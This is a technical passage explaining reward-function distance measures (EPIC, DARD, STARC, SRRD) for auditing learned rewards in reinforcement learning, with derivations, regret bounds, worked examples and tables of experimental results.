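Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. For example, when $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of −10 everywhere adds $-9 + 10 = 1$ to each transition. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is not potential shaping, but it multiplies every policy's return by that number and so keeps their order. Gleave and colleagues combine the two changes. They count $R_A$ and $R_B$ as equivalent if

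$$R_B = \lambda R_A + F$$

for some positive number $\lambda$ and some shaping bonus $F$ whose potential is bounded.

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for any starting states and transition dynamics, provided the agent uses the same $\gamma$ as the shaping bonus. A bonus built with $\gamma = 0.99$ is not potential shaping for an agent that discounts by 0.9.

This definition helps separate harmless dependences from faults. Suppose a reward model for opening a drawer depends on the position of the robot's hand. If it adds a potential-based bonus for moving towards the handle, with a matching penalty for moving away, the optimal policy is still to open the drawer. If it adds a reward for every second the hand is near the handle, the optimal policy may be to hover there. Editing the hand's position would change the score in both cases, but only the second dependence is a fault.

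### Removing the shaping

To compare two rewards, EPIC first replaces each one with a canonical version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The auditor chooses a distribution of states $\mathcal D_S$ and a distribution of actions $\mathcal D_A$. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two independent random states and $A$ a random action. The canonical reward is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

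The formula starts with the reward for the transition, adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. The last term is a constant that centres the result. With $m$ as the average potential, we can see why this removes shaping by working out what shaping adds to each term.

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
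| $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')]$ | $\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma m$ |
| $-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$ | $\gamma m - \gamma^2 m$ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero for any potential. This requires $S$ and $S'$ to have the same distribution, so that the average potential is $m$ in every row.

The second stage removes differences of scale. The auditor draws transitions from a coverage distribution $\mathcal D$, calculates both canonical rewards for each, and finds their Pearson correlation $\rho$. The distance is

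$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance is 0 if the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive number leaves the correlation $\rho$ unchanged.

EPIC is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, $D(A,C) \le D(A,B) + D(B,C)$, but two different reward functions can be at distance 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this last property makes a pseudometric well suited to recognising equivalent rewards whose numerical values differ.

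### A worked example

Suppose an environment has two states, 0 and 1, a single action and $\gamma = 0.5$. The reward is 1 for arriving in state 1 and 0 for arriving in state 0. Shaping with potentials of 0 in state 0 and 2 in state 1 changes these rewards. For example, the move from 0 to 1 gains $0.5 \times 2 - 0 = 1$, so its reward rises from 1 to 2.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical, original | Canonical, shaped |
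|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If all four transitions are equally likely, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.71, and so a Pearson distance of 0.38. An auditor who skipped the first stage would therefore report a substantial difference between two equivalent rewards.

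To canonicalise the shaped reward, note that the average reward for leaving state 0 is $(0+2)/2 = 1$, the average for leaving state 1 is $(-2+0)/2 = -1$, and the overall average is 0. For the move from 0 to 1, the canonical reward is then

$$2 + 0.5 \times (-1) - 1 - 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

For the original reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the same move gives $1 + 0.25 - 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The last two columns of the table match in every row, so the EPIC distance is 0.

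Rewards with a different goal are at a nonzero distance from those in the table. A reward of 1 for staying in the same state has canonical values of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which are uncorrelated with those in the table, so its distance is 0.71. A reward of 1 for arriving in state 0 is at distance 1. This example has only one action, so the agent has no choices to make. Adding more actions would not change these distances, because none of the rewards depends on the action.

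### Calculating the distance for a neural network

Averaging over every state is impossible for most learned rewards, so Gleave and colleagues use samples. They draw one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and a second batch of states and actions, which they use to estimate the averages for each transition in the first. With 4,096 samples in each batch, 25 comparisons on a simple task took 17 seconds, while training policies on the same rewards took more than four hours.

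The number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the two batch sizes, though, and $4{,}096^2$ is about 17 million. This takes little compute for the small networks in these experiments, but a large video reward model that took a hundredth of a second per evaluation would need about two days. The averages also pair states at random, including states that no action connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values may be inaccurate.

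### A bound on regret

If the EPIC distance between $R_A$ and $R_B$ is small, a policy optimised for one should do well under the other. Gleave and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for the two rewards, and let $G_A$ be the expected return under $R_A$. If there are finitely many states and actions, then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

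The left-hand side is the regret of following $\pi_B$. On the right, $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward (its root mean square over the coverage distribution), and $K$ measures how well that distribution covers what the two policies do. It must satisfy

$$K\,\mathcal D(s,a,s') \;\ge\; \mathcal D_\pi(t,s,a,s')$$

for both policies, every time step $t$ and every transition, where $\mathcal D_\pi(t,s,a,s')$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ makes that transition at time $t$. If a policy makes some transition with probability 0.5 and the coverage distribution gives it 0.001, $K$ must be at least 500. If the coverage distribution leaves the transition out altogether, no $K$ is large enough and there is no bound.

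The 16 comes from three steps in the proof:

1. Divide each canonical reward by its own size. The average absolute difference between the two results is at most $2D_{\text{EPIC}}$.
2. For either policy, the returns under these two rewards differ by at most $K/(1-\gamma)$ times that average difference. The regret combines two such gaps, which brings the factor to 4.
3. Convert back to the original scale. The canonical reward is a sum of four terms, each no larger on average than $R_A$, so this multiplies the bound by at most $4\lVert R_A\rVert_2$.

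Skalse and colleagues found that the first step works only if the coverage distribution is the same as the one used for canonicalisation, in which the old state, the action and the new state are independent. The original paper leaves this condition ambiguous. Transitions recorded from a moving robot do not meet it, because where the robot ends up depends on where it was.

The theorem also applies to environments the auditor has never tried, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the two policies would make there. But the guarantee is very loose. In a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for arriving in one particular square, and uniform coverage, $K$ could be as high as $100^2 \times 4 = 40{,}000$ and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is 0.1, so the bound on regret is 6.4 million times the distance. To guarantee a regret below 1, when the best possible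 return is about 100, the distance would have to be below 0.00000016. In the maze experiment below, sampling noise alone produced a distance of about 0.00005 between the true reward and itself. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but an auditor who measures a distance of 0.03 needs experiments to judge whether that is small enough.

A large EPIC distance does not guarantee high regret, and regret can even be zero. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so errors in the reward don't matter. Gleave and colleagues give a less extreme example in a small grid, using two reward functions, only one of which has a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. If every move succeeds, the same path is optimal under both. If the agent sometimes slips, the cliff penalty makes it worth taking a penalty of 1 to walk further from the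 edge. The EPIC distance is 0.27 in both cases. It therefore reflects a difference that is irrelevant to an agent that never slips, but that would matter if the agent might later work where it can slip.

### Comparison with two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues built two alternatives for comparison. One, episode return correlation, adds up each reward over whole episodes and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. It is easy to calculate, but shaping changes an episode's return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which can distort the distance if episodes start in different states. If both rewards are shaped with potentials that are very large in one starting state and very negative in another, any two rewards look identical when the potentials have the same sign in each state and opposite when their signs differ.

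The other alternative searches for the nearest equivalent reward. It trains a neural network to find the potential and scale that bring one reward as close as possible to the other, and takes the remaining difference as the distance. This would be accurate if the search always succeeded, but gradient descent often stops before finding the best potential and scale.

In the first test, Gleave and colleagues wrote the rewards by hand, so they knew which pairs were equivalent. An agent accelerates left or right along a line and has to reach the middle. One reward function rewards the agent only near the middle, and another is a shaped version of it. EPIC put this pair less than 0.001 apart, while episode return correlation gave a distance of 0.56 and the nearest-equivalent search gave 0.58. EPIC was not better on every task. For a one-legged robot, it put every running reward about 0.71 from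 every backflipping reward, whereas episode return correlation gave smaller distances when both rewarded movement in the same direction.

### Predicting the return of trained policies

The second test used learned rewards for a task in which a point must travel around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models on synthetic data generated from the true reward. One learned from numerical reward labels and one from preferences between short clips. The other two learned from expert demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy and a reward together. One AIRL model scored only states, and the other scored states and actions.

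They measured each model's distance from the true reward over three coverage distributions, recorded from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved, where policies from the first maze run into the wall. They measured all the distances in the original maze. The returns are averages over nine training runs, and higher is better.

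| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
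| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance correctly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even after the wall moved, but it did not correctly rank the two good ones. The reward learned from preferences was further from the true reward than the one learned from labels, yet it produced better policies in the changed maze, better even than those trained on the true reward. The test was also fairly easy, because the four rewards fell into two widely separated groups. Checkpoints saved while the reward models were training provide stronger evidence, since distance and regret rose and fell together across them.

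In the AIRL results, the policies that trained alongside these two rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. An auditor who watched them would have approved both rewards. But new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did very badly, probably because they reached transitions on which the rewards were wrong.

### How much the coverage distribution matters

Changing the coverage distribution changed EPIC's distances for the four learned rewards by less than a factor of two and never changed their order. The other two measures were less stable. With random coverage, the nearest-equivalent search put the states-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from preferences, but only twice as far with expert coverage. For episode return correlation, the same ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

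EPIC distances can change substantially under a badly chosen distribution. Gleave and colleagues also tested deliberately bad ones, including one that confined the point to a tiny square away from the goal. In that test, the distance of the reward learned from labels rose from about 0.03 to 0.71, which moved that reward from first to third among the four.

The "mirage" in the table's last row is a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to defeat these methods. It matches the true reward almost everywhere, but pays more near one distant spot behind the wall than at the goal, so a policy optimised for it gets a very poor true return. Although this spurious objective was planted and the right answer was known, EPIC failed to detect it with two of the three coverage distributions. With random coverage, the mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned reward did. With expert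 coverage, it was indistinguishable from the true reward, because an expert never goes near the distant spot. EPIC detected the mirage only with the mixture, which often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal.

Recordings of people doing a task well contain transitions similar to an expert's, so they are a poor coverage distribution on their own. Gleave and colleagues sensibly recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but checking that coverage is broad enough requires some idea of which states an optimised policy might reach. For example, Tien and colleagues' reaching arm spun far faster than in any recording in its training data, and random actions might not have reached such speeds either.

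### Without a true reward

All these results required the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes for when there is none.

One is a trusted proxy. If the true reward $R$ is expensive to evaluate, for instance because each evaluation requires a careful human judgement, the auditor can pay for a large set of evaluations once and fit a proxy $R_P$ to them. By the triangle inequality, any learned reward $\hat R$ then satisfies

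$$D(\hat R, R) \le D(\hat R, R_P) + D(R_P, R).$$

If the proxy is within 0.10 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.05 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. The 0.10 is the weak point, because the auditor has to establish it by some other means. If the people who supplied the evaluations consistently gave high ratings for the wrong thing, the proxy is farther from the true reward than the auditor thinks.

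The other substitute is to train several reward models with different methods or data and group those that are close together. Gleave and colleagues argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods produced similar results. They add that an auditor could study one member of a cluster with interpretability tools and use the regret bound to extend the conclusions to the rest.

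They did not test clustering, but their maze distances allow a partial check. With mixed coverage, the triangle inequality implies that the two good rewards, learned from labels and from preferences, are at most $0.026 + 0.057 = 0.083$ apart. The two AIRL rewards are at least $0.894 - 0.404 = 0.490$ apart, and each is more than 0.34 from both good rewards. Clustering would therefore have picked out the good rewards. With expert coverage, however, it would have grouped the mirage reward with them, since that reward is at most 0.034 from the one learned from labels.

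The maze experiment was also favourable to clustering, because the training data came from the true reward and the models had no common source of bias. In a hypothetical example where models do share a bias, the true reward is for reaching cheese in a maze. Three reward models learned from the same demonstrations and give equal weight to the cheese and to the top right corner, with small independent errors (standard deviation 0.3). A fourth learned from other data and responds only to the cheese, but with larger errors (standard deviation 0.5). The cheese and corner parts of the canonical reward are uncorrelated over the coverage distribution, and each has a standard deviation of 1.

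| Comparison | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two biased models | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Biased model and fourth model | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Biased model and true reward | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Fourth model and true reward | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The three biased models form a tight cluster, so the fourth looks like the outlier, although it is the closest to the true reward. An auditor who trusted the largest cluster would choose a reward function that favors going to the corner. Real reward models often share a source of bias, such as the same annotators or the same pretrained language model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit biases from the pretrained models they are built on.

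Taking the coverage distribution from the demonstrations would make matters worse. If the cheese was always in the corner, the two parts of the reward coincide on every transition, and the biased models have an EPIC distance of only 0.07 from the true reward. Even an auditor who had the true reward would then approve them and prefer them to the fourth model.

Disagreement between reward models is more informative than agreement. If two models are 0.44 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one is 0.22 or more from the true reward, whatever that is. The auditor can find the transitions on which the models' canonical rewards differ most and ask people to judge them. In the example, many of these transitions would involve the corner without the cheese.

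## Distances that use the environment's dynamics, and what a distance reveals about a spurious reward

EPIC pairs states at random, which includes impossible moves, such as a household robot jumping from the kitchen to the bedroom in a single step. A learned reward's scores for these moves may be almost arbitrary. But random pairing also lets EPIC work without knowledge of the environment's dynamics (the probability of each next state after an action), and its distance stays valid if the dynamics change.

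Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues introduce the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. DARD uses a model of the environment's dynamics to compare rewards only on transitions that are possible or nearly possible. It assumes that the auditor knows or can learn the dynamics, and that the dynamics will stay similar in deployment.

### Keeping to possible transitions

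DARD replaces EPIC's canonical reward with

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $A$ is a random action, $S'$ is a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that could follow $s'$. The potentials that shaping adds to the four terms cancel, as they do in EPIC. The distance is again the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards.

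Only the last term can still include impossible moves, because it pairs a successor $S'$ of $s$ with a successor $S''$ of $s'$. Suppose a robot's hand can move at most 1 cm per step and has just moved from 0 to 1 cm. $S'$ then lies between −1 and 1 cm and $S''$ between 0 and 2 cm, so the last term can include moves of up to 3 cm. A 3 cm move is impossible in one step, but a reward model is more likely to score it sensibly than an 80 cm jump.

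Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent crosses a field of bouncing balls, and in the other, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. They used transitions from random actions to measure the distance of several rewards from the true one. They also trained a policy on each reward and measured the policy's return under the true reward.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: return |
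|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped, with random scores for impossible moves | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from labels, with randomly paired states in training | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

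The third and fourth rows support the explanation that impossible moves distort EPIC distances. When training included randomly paired states, the EPIC distance on the balls task fell from 0.690 to 0.014, although the policies were equally good. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because Wulfe and colleagues chose inputs for the balls task that would make a reward model fail on impossible moves.

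On the arm task, EPIC placed the reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels, although the preference-based reward led to a far worse policy. DARD ranked the two correctly, but their distances differed only slightly, at 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one. On the balls task, a reward with a larger DARD distance, 0.110, led to a policy that beat the one trained on the true reward. So DARD can help to rank rewards within a task, but no single threshold would separate good rewards from bad ones on both tasks.

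Replacing the true dynamics with a learned model usually made little difference to the distances. The largest discrepancies were on the arm task with expert coverage, where one distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. Errors in the dynamics model can therefore make a reward look better than it is.

DARD also works poorly when every possible next state has nearly the same reward. If a reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, so that $R(s,a,s') = x(s')$, the formula reduces to

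$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = x(s') - \mathbb{E}[x(S')],$$

which compares the new state with the others that the agent could have reached. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a goal in centimetres, and each step covers 0.1 cm. These differences are then about 0.1 at most, and a reward model with errors of 0.5 would drown them out. Wulfe and colleagues found this weakness in the point maze that Gleave and colleagues had used to test EPIC.

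### Matching the distance to regret

Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD was introduced without a regret bound. They also give an example where DARD assigns a nonzero distance to two rewards that agree on every possible transition, because the rewards differ on impossible ones. They propose instead a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison).

STARC starts from the fact that more changes to a reward are harmless if the dynamics are fixed. One of these is redistribution over next states, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average:

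$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}[R_1(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S')],$$

where $\tau$ is the transition function. For example, suppose that pushing a door opens it half the time. A reward of 1 for pushing has the same average as a reward of 2 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't. Impossible transitions have a probability of zero, so their rewards can change freely too. In a fixed environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

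A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function $c$ that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide each result by its size, $n(c(R))$, unless the size is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for instance as the length of the difference between them.

One suitable canonicalisation is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). Choose any fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be its expected return from state $s$. Then

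$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

This is how much better action $a$ is than the average choice of $\pi$. It removes shaping because shaping lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, and it removes redistribution because it averages over next states.

In the door example, suppose the robot can also wait, which pays 0.5, and the episode ends after one action. A random policy has an expected return of 0.75 under either reward, so both canonical rewards are 0.25 for pushing and −0.25 for waiting, and their STARC distance is 0. Their EPIC distance is above 0, which makes sense if the robot might move to a building with stiffer doors. If pushing worked only 10% of the time there, it would still earn more than waiting under the first reward, but less under the second.

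### Upper and lower bounds

Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under two rewards, and let $d$ be their STARC distance. Suppose training replaces policy $\pi_1$ with a policy $\pi_2$ that does at least as well under the second reward, so $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if there are finitely many states and actions,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d$$

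for some constant $U$. The left-hand side is the regret under the first reward, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They also prove a lower bound. For some constant $L > 0$, there is always at least one such pair of policies whose regret is at least $L$ times the same bracket times $d$.

The upper bound means a small enough distance guarantees low regret. The lower bound means a large distance always reflects a difference that could matter to some policy in this environment. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. But the theorems only prove that the constants exist, so the bounds may be loose, and the worst case may involve policies that no real training run would produce.

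EPIC distance gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret when regret is measured as a fraction of the range of possible returns. EPIC's own upper bound uses the typical size of the reward instead, which large rewards on impossible transitions can increase without affecting any policy. Suppose two canonical rewards have the same part from impossible transitions, with a standard deviation of 10, and opposite parts from possible transitions, with a standard deviation of 1. If the parts are uncorrelated, the rewards have a correlation of $(100-1)/(100+1) \approx 0.98$ and an EPIC distance of 0.10, yet they reward opposite behaviour. Making the shared part ten times larger lowers the distance to 0.01. The two door rewards rule out a lower bound, since their EPIC distance is above zero but swapping one for the other causes no regret.

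To find out how much this matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, DARD's was 0.782 and VAL's was 0.856. Measuring sizes and differences by absolute values instead of squares raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. Even that leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained ($1 - 0.873^2 \approx 0.24$).

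DARD's small lead over EPIC here probably understates its value for learned rewards. DARD was designed for rewards that are less reliable on impossible transitions than on possible ones, and the random rewards in this experiment don't have that problem.

Estimating VAL is harder in a continuous environment. Skalse and colleagues tried it on the reaching arm, using a version in which 0 means two rewards are equivalent, about 1.41 means they are unrelated, and 2 means they are opposite. A shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0, but it scored 0.90 because of sampling noise. A reward with a second, less valuable target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38, and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The order is correct, but an auditor who saw only the 0.90 would have rejected a reward equivalent to the true one.

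### Samples that cover few transitions

Sometimes the auditor has reward values only for recorded transitions, for example because people labelled them. Such recordings omit most combinations of state, action and next state. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 40,000 of these combinations, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can produce at most 400.

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos show how missing transitions affect EPIC. They shaped a constant reward at random 1,000 times in an environment with eight states. The canonical reward of a given transition should have been 0 every time, and it was when the sample included every transition. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing, because EPIC still divided its sums by the full number of transitions.

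Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma \bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(s,S_2) - \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_4) \\ &+ \gamma\big[\bar R(S_3,S_6) - \bar R(S_2,S_6)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \bar R(S_4,S_5)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

Here $\bar R(X,Y)$ is the average reward, over random actions, for moving from $X$ to $Y$. $S_1$ follows $s'$ and $S_2$ follows $s$. $S_3$ is any starting state in the sample, $S_4$ follows $S_3$, $S_5$ follows $S_1$, and $S_6$ follows $S_2$. The first line resembles DARD, except that its last average covers the whole sample instead of the neighbourhood of one transition. The first line alone would leave some shaping, which the second line cancels.

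Missing transitions still prevent the shaping from cancelling completely. Let $M$ be the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the leftover shaping, divided by the largest possible canonical reward, is at most $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. The proof assumes that the sample includes nearly all the transitions that follow the ordinary dynamics. The comparison also favours SRRD because its formula has more terms, which makes that divisor larger.

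The experiments are more convincing. On 20 × 20 grids, SRRD needed smaller samples than the other distances to recognise shaped copies of a reward. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, samples covered less than 10% of transitions, and EPIC did little better than comparing rewards without canonicalisation.

Another test used rewards to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, across seven domains and four ways of obtaining the rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. In a simulated drone battle, for example, one method of inferring rewards gave 78% accuracy with SRRD, 64% with EPIC and 65% with DARD. These tests show that SRRD can identify related rewards, but none of them included a planted spurious objective.

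### How coverage hides a spurious reward

A small example shows how strongly the choice of transitions affects a distance. Suppose a robot should put a cup on a tray, and a lamp usually lights when the cup is there. The true reward $x$ is 1 if the robot's move leads to a state with the cup on the tray, and 0 otherwise. The learned reward $z$ is 1 if the lamp is lit in that state. If $m$ is the average of $x$, EPIC's canonical version of the true reward is

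$$x(s') + \gamma m - m - \gamma m = x(s') - m.$$

The same holds for $z$, so the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between $x$ and $z$. If each is 1 in half of the transitions and they match in a fraction $p$ of transitions, their correlation is $2p-1$ and the distance is $\sqrt{1-p}$.

| Share of transitions where cup and lamp match | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
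| 98% | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0% | −1 | 1 |

The learned reward and the harm it can do are the same in every row. If the robot can switch the lamp on directly, a policy optimised for $z$ will do that and ignore the cup. But an auditor who used transitions from ordinary recordings might find a distance of 0.14 and conclude that the reward was nearly right. An auditor who varied the cup and lamp independently would find 0.71.

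DARD and STARC reduce this problem but don't remove it. DARD also averages over random actions from each recorded state, so it can detect the fault if the robot is next to the lamp switch in any of those states. STARC's VAL accounts for everything a random policy would do from a state onward, so it can detect the fault from farther away, but random actions may rarely reach a distant switch.

Tien and colleagues observed a similar effect in learned rewards. They measured the EPIC distances between the learned rewards and the true reward, first on the transitions used for reward learning and then on those reached while optimising a policy.

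| Reward model | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on states reached by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, noisy preferences | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, perfect preferences | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |

On the reward-learning data, the model trained on noisy preferences looked closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect preferences. On the states that optimisation reached, the model trained on perfect preferences looked closer, and it also led to better policies. The differences are small and come from three training runs, so the reversal alone is modest evidence. More strikingly, the larger network looked better than the smaller one on the reward-learning data, but its scores were uncorrelated with the true reward on the states that optimisation reached.

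These distances varied by up to a factor of three with the coverage distribution, whereas Gleave and colleagues had found EPIC fairly stable. However, the fault is sometimes detectable even on the reward-learning data. When the feeding robot's reward model received no information about the food, its distance on those data was 0.684, compared with 0.165 for a model with all the relevant inputs.

An auditor can fill in the last column only after training a policy on the learned reward, and avoiding that training is EPIC's main practical advantage. Once the policy is trained, an auditor with the true reward could measure the policy's return instead.

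### Low error without low regret

The same problem affects any measure of average error, including test accuracy. Suppose a policy makes a single choice among many outcomes, and the best outcome has a true reward of 1. The learned reward is exactly right except for one bad outcome, which has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1.1. If that outcome makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error is only 0.0011. About 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs include it, so the learned reward predicts at least 99.8% of preferences correctly. A policy optimised for the learned reward chooses the bad outcome every time and has a regret of 1, the largest possible.

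Low error guarantees low regret if the data cover every outcome well enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error, and suppose every outcome makes up at least a share $p_{\min}$ of the data.

1. The error on any one outcome is at most $\varepsilon/p_{\min}$, since a larger one would push the average above $\varepsilon$.
2. At worst, the learned reward overrates the chosen outcome by this amount and underrates the best one by the same amount.
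3. The regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/p_{\min}$.

With 100 equally common outcomes and an average error of 0.001, the regret is at most 0.2. With a million outcomes, the bound is 2,000, which is uninformative when regret cannot exceed 1. In tasks with many steps, transitions replace outcomes, and the constant $K$ in EPIC's regret bound corresponds to $1/p_{\min}$. The bound for a robot's learned reward is usually uninformative too, because the training data leave out nearly everything the robot could do.

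Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but performance got even worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's states from those in the data, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. This failed because the policy exploited the classifier as well as the reward model.

The same kind of classifier can measure how far a policy has drifted, and unlike EPIC it doesn't need the true reward. For the feeding robot, the estimated drift was 4.7 with a reward learned from perfect preferences, 13.2 with noisy ones and 45.7 when information about the food was missing. But on one version of the reaching task, noisy preferences led to slightly less drift than perfect ones (6.7 against 7.4). An auditor can therefore treat large drift as a warning, but can't assume a reward is sound because the drift is small.

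### Distances on large reward models

Researchers now apply EPIC to much larger reward models, mostly in simulators that come with a true reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to reward a simulated humanoid for poses such as kneeling. Most of the poses had no true reward, so they used human labels of whether each state showed the pose as the reference. For such yes-or-no goals, EPIC depends only on the correlation between score and label, as in the cup example. They report that the distance predicted policy performance well. But if the labelled images of kneeling also shared a camera angle that the other images lacked, a reward for that angle would also have a small distance from the labels.

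*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) compared four visual reward models with hand-written rewards on simulated robot tasks. Its own model, REDS, was the closest to the hand-written rewards on every task, but its distances of 0.47 to 0.54 correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56. The weakest model had a distance of about 0.70, the level of an unrelated reward. On a furniture assembly task, REDS had a distance of 0.07, but the reference there was the division of the task into subtasks, which is the kind of information REDS learns from.

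*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports much lower EPIC distances after fine-tuning a vision-language reward model. These studies use distance as a convenient benchmark score, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends when the data include true rewards. Distances can also show when learning goes wrong. In a small grid world, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that rewards learned from preferences began to move away from the true reward after 400,000 training steps.

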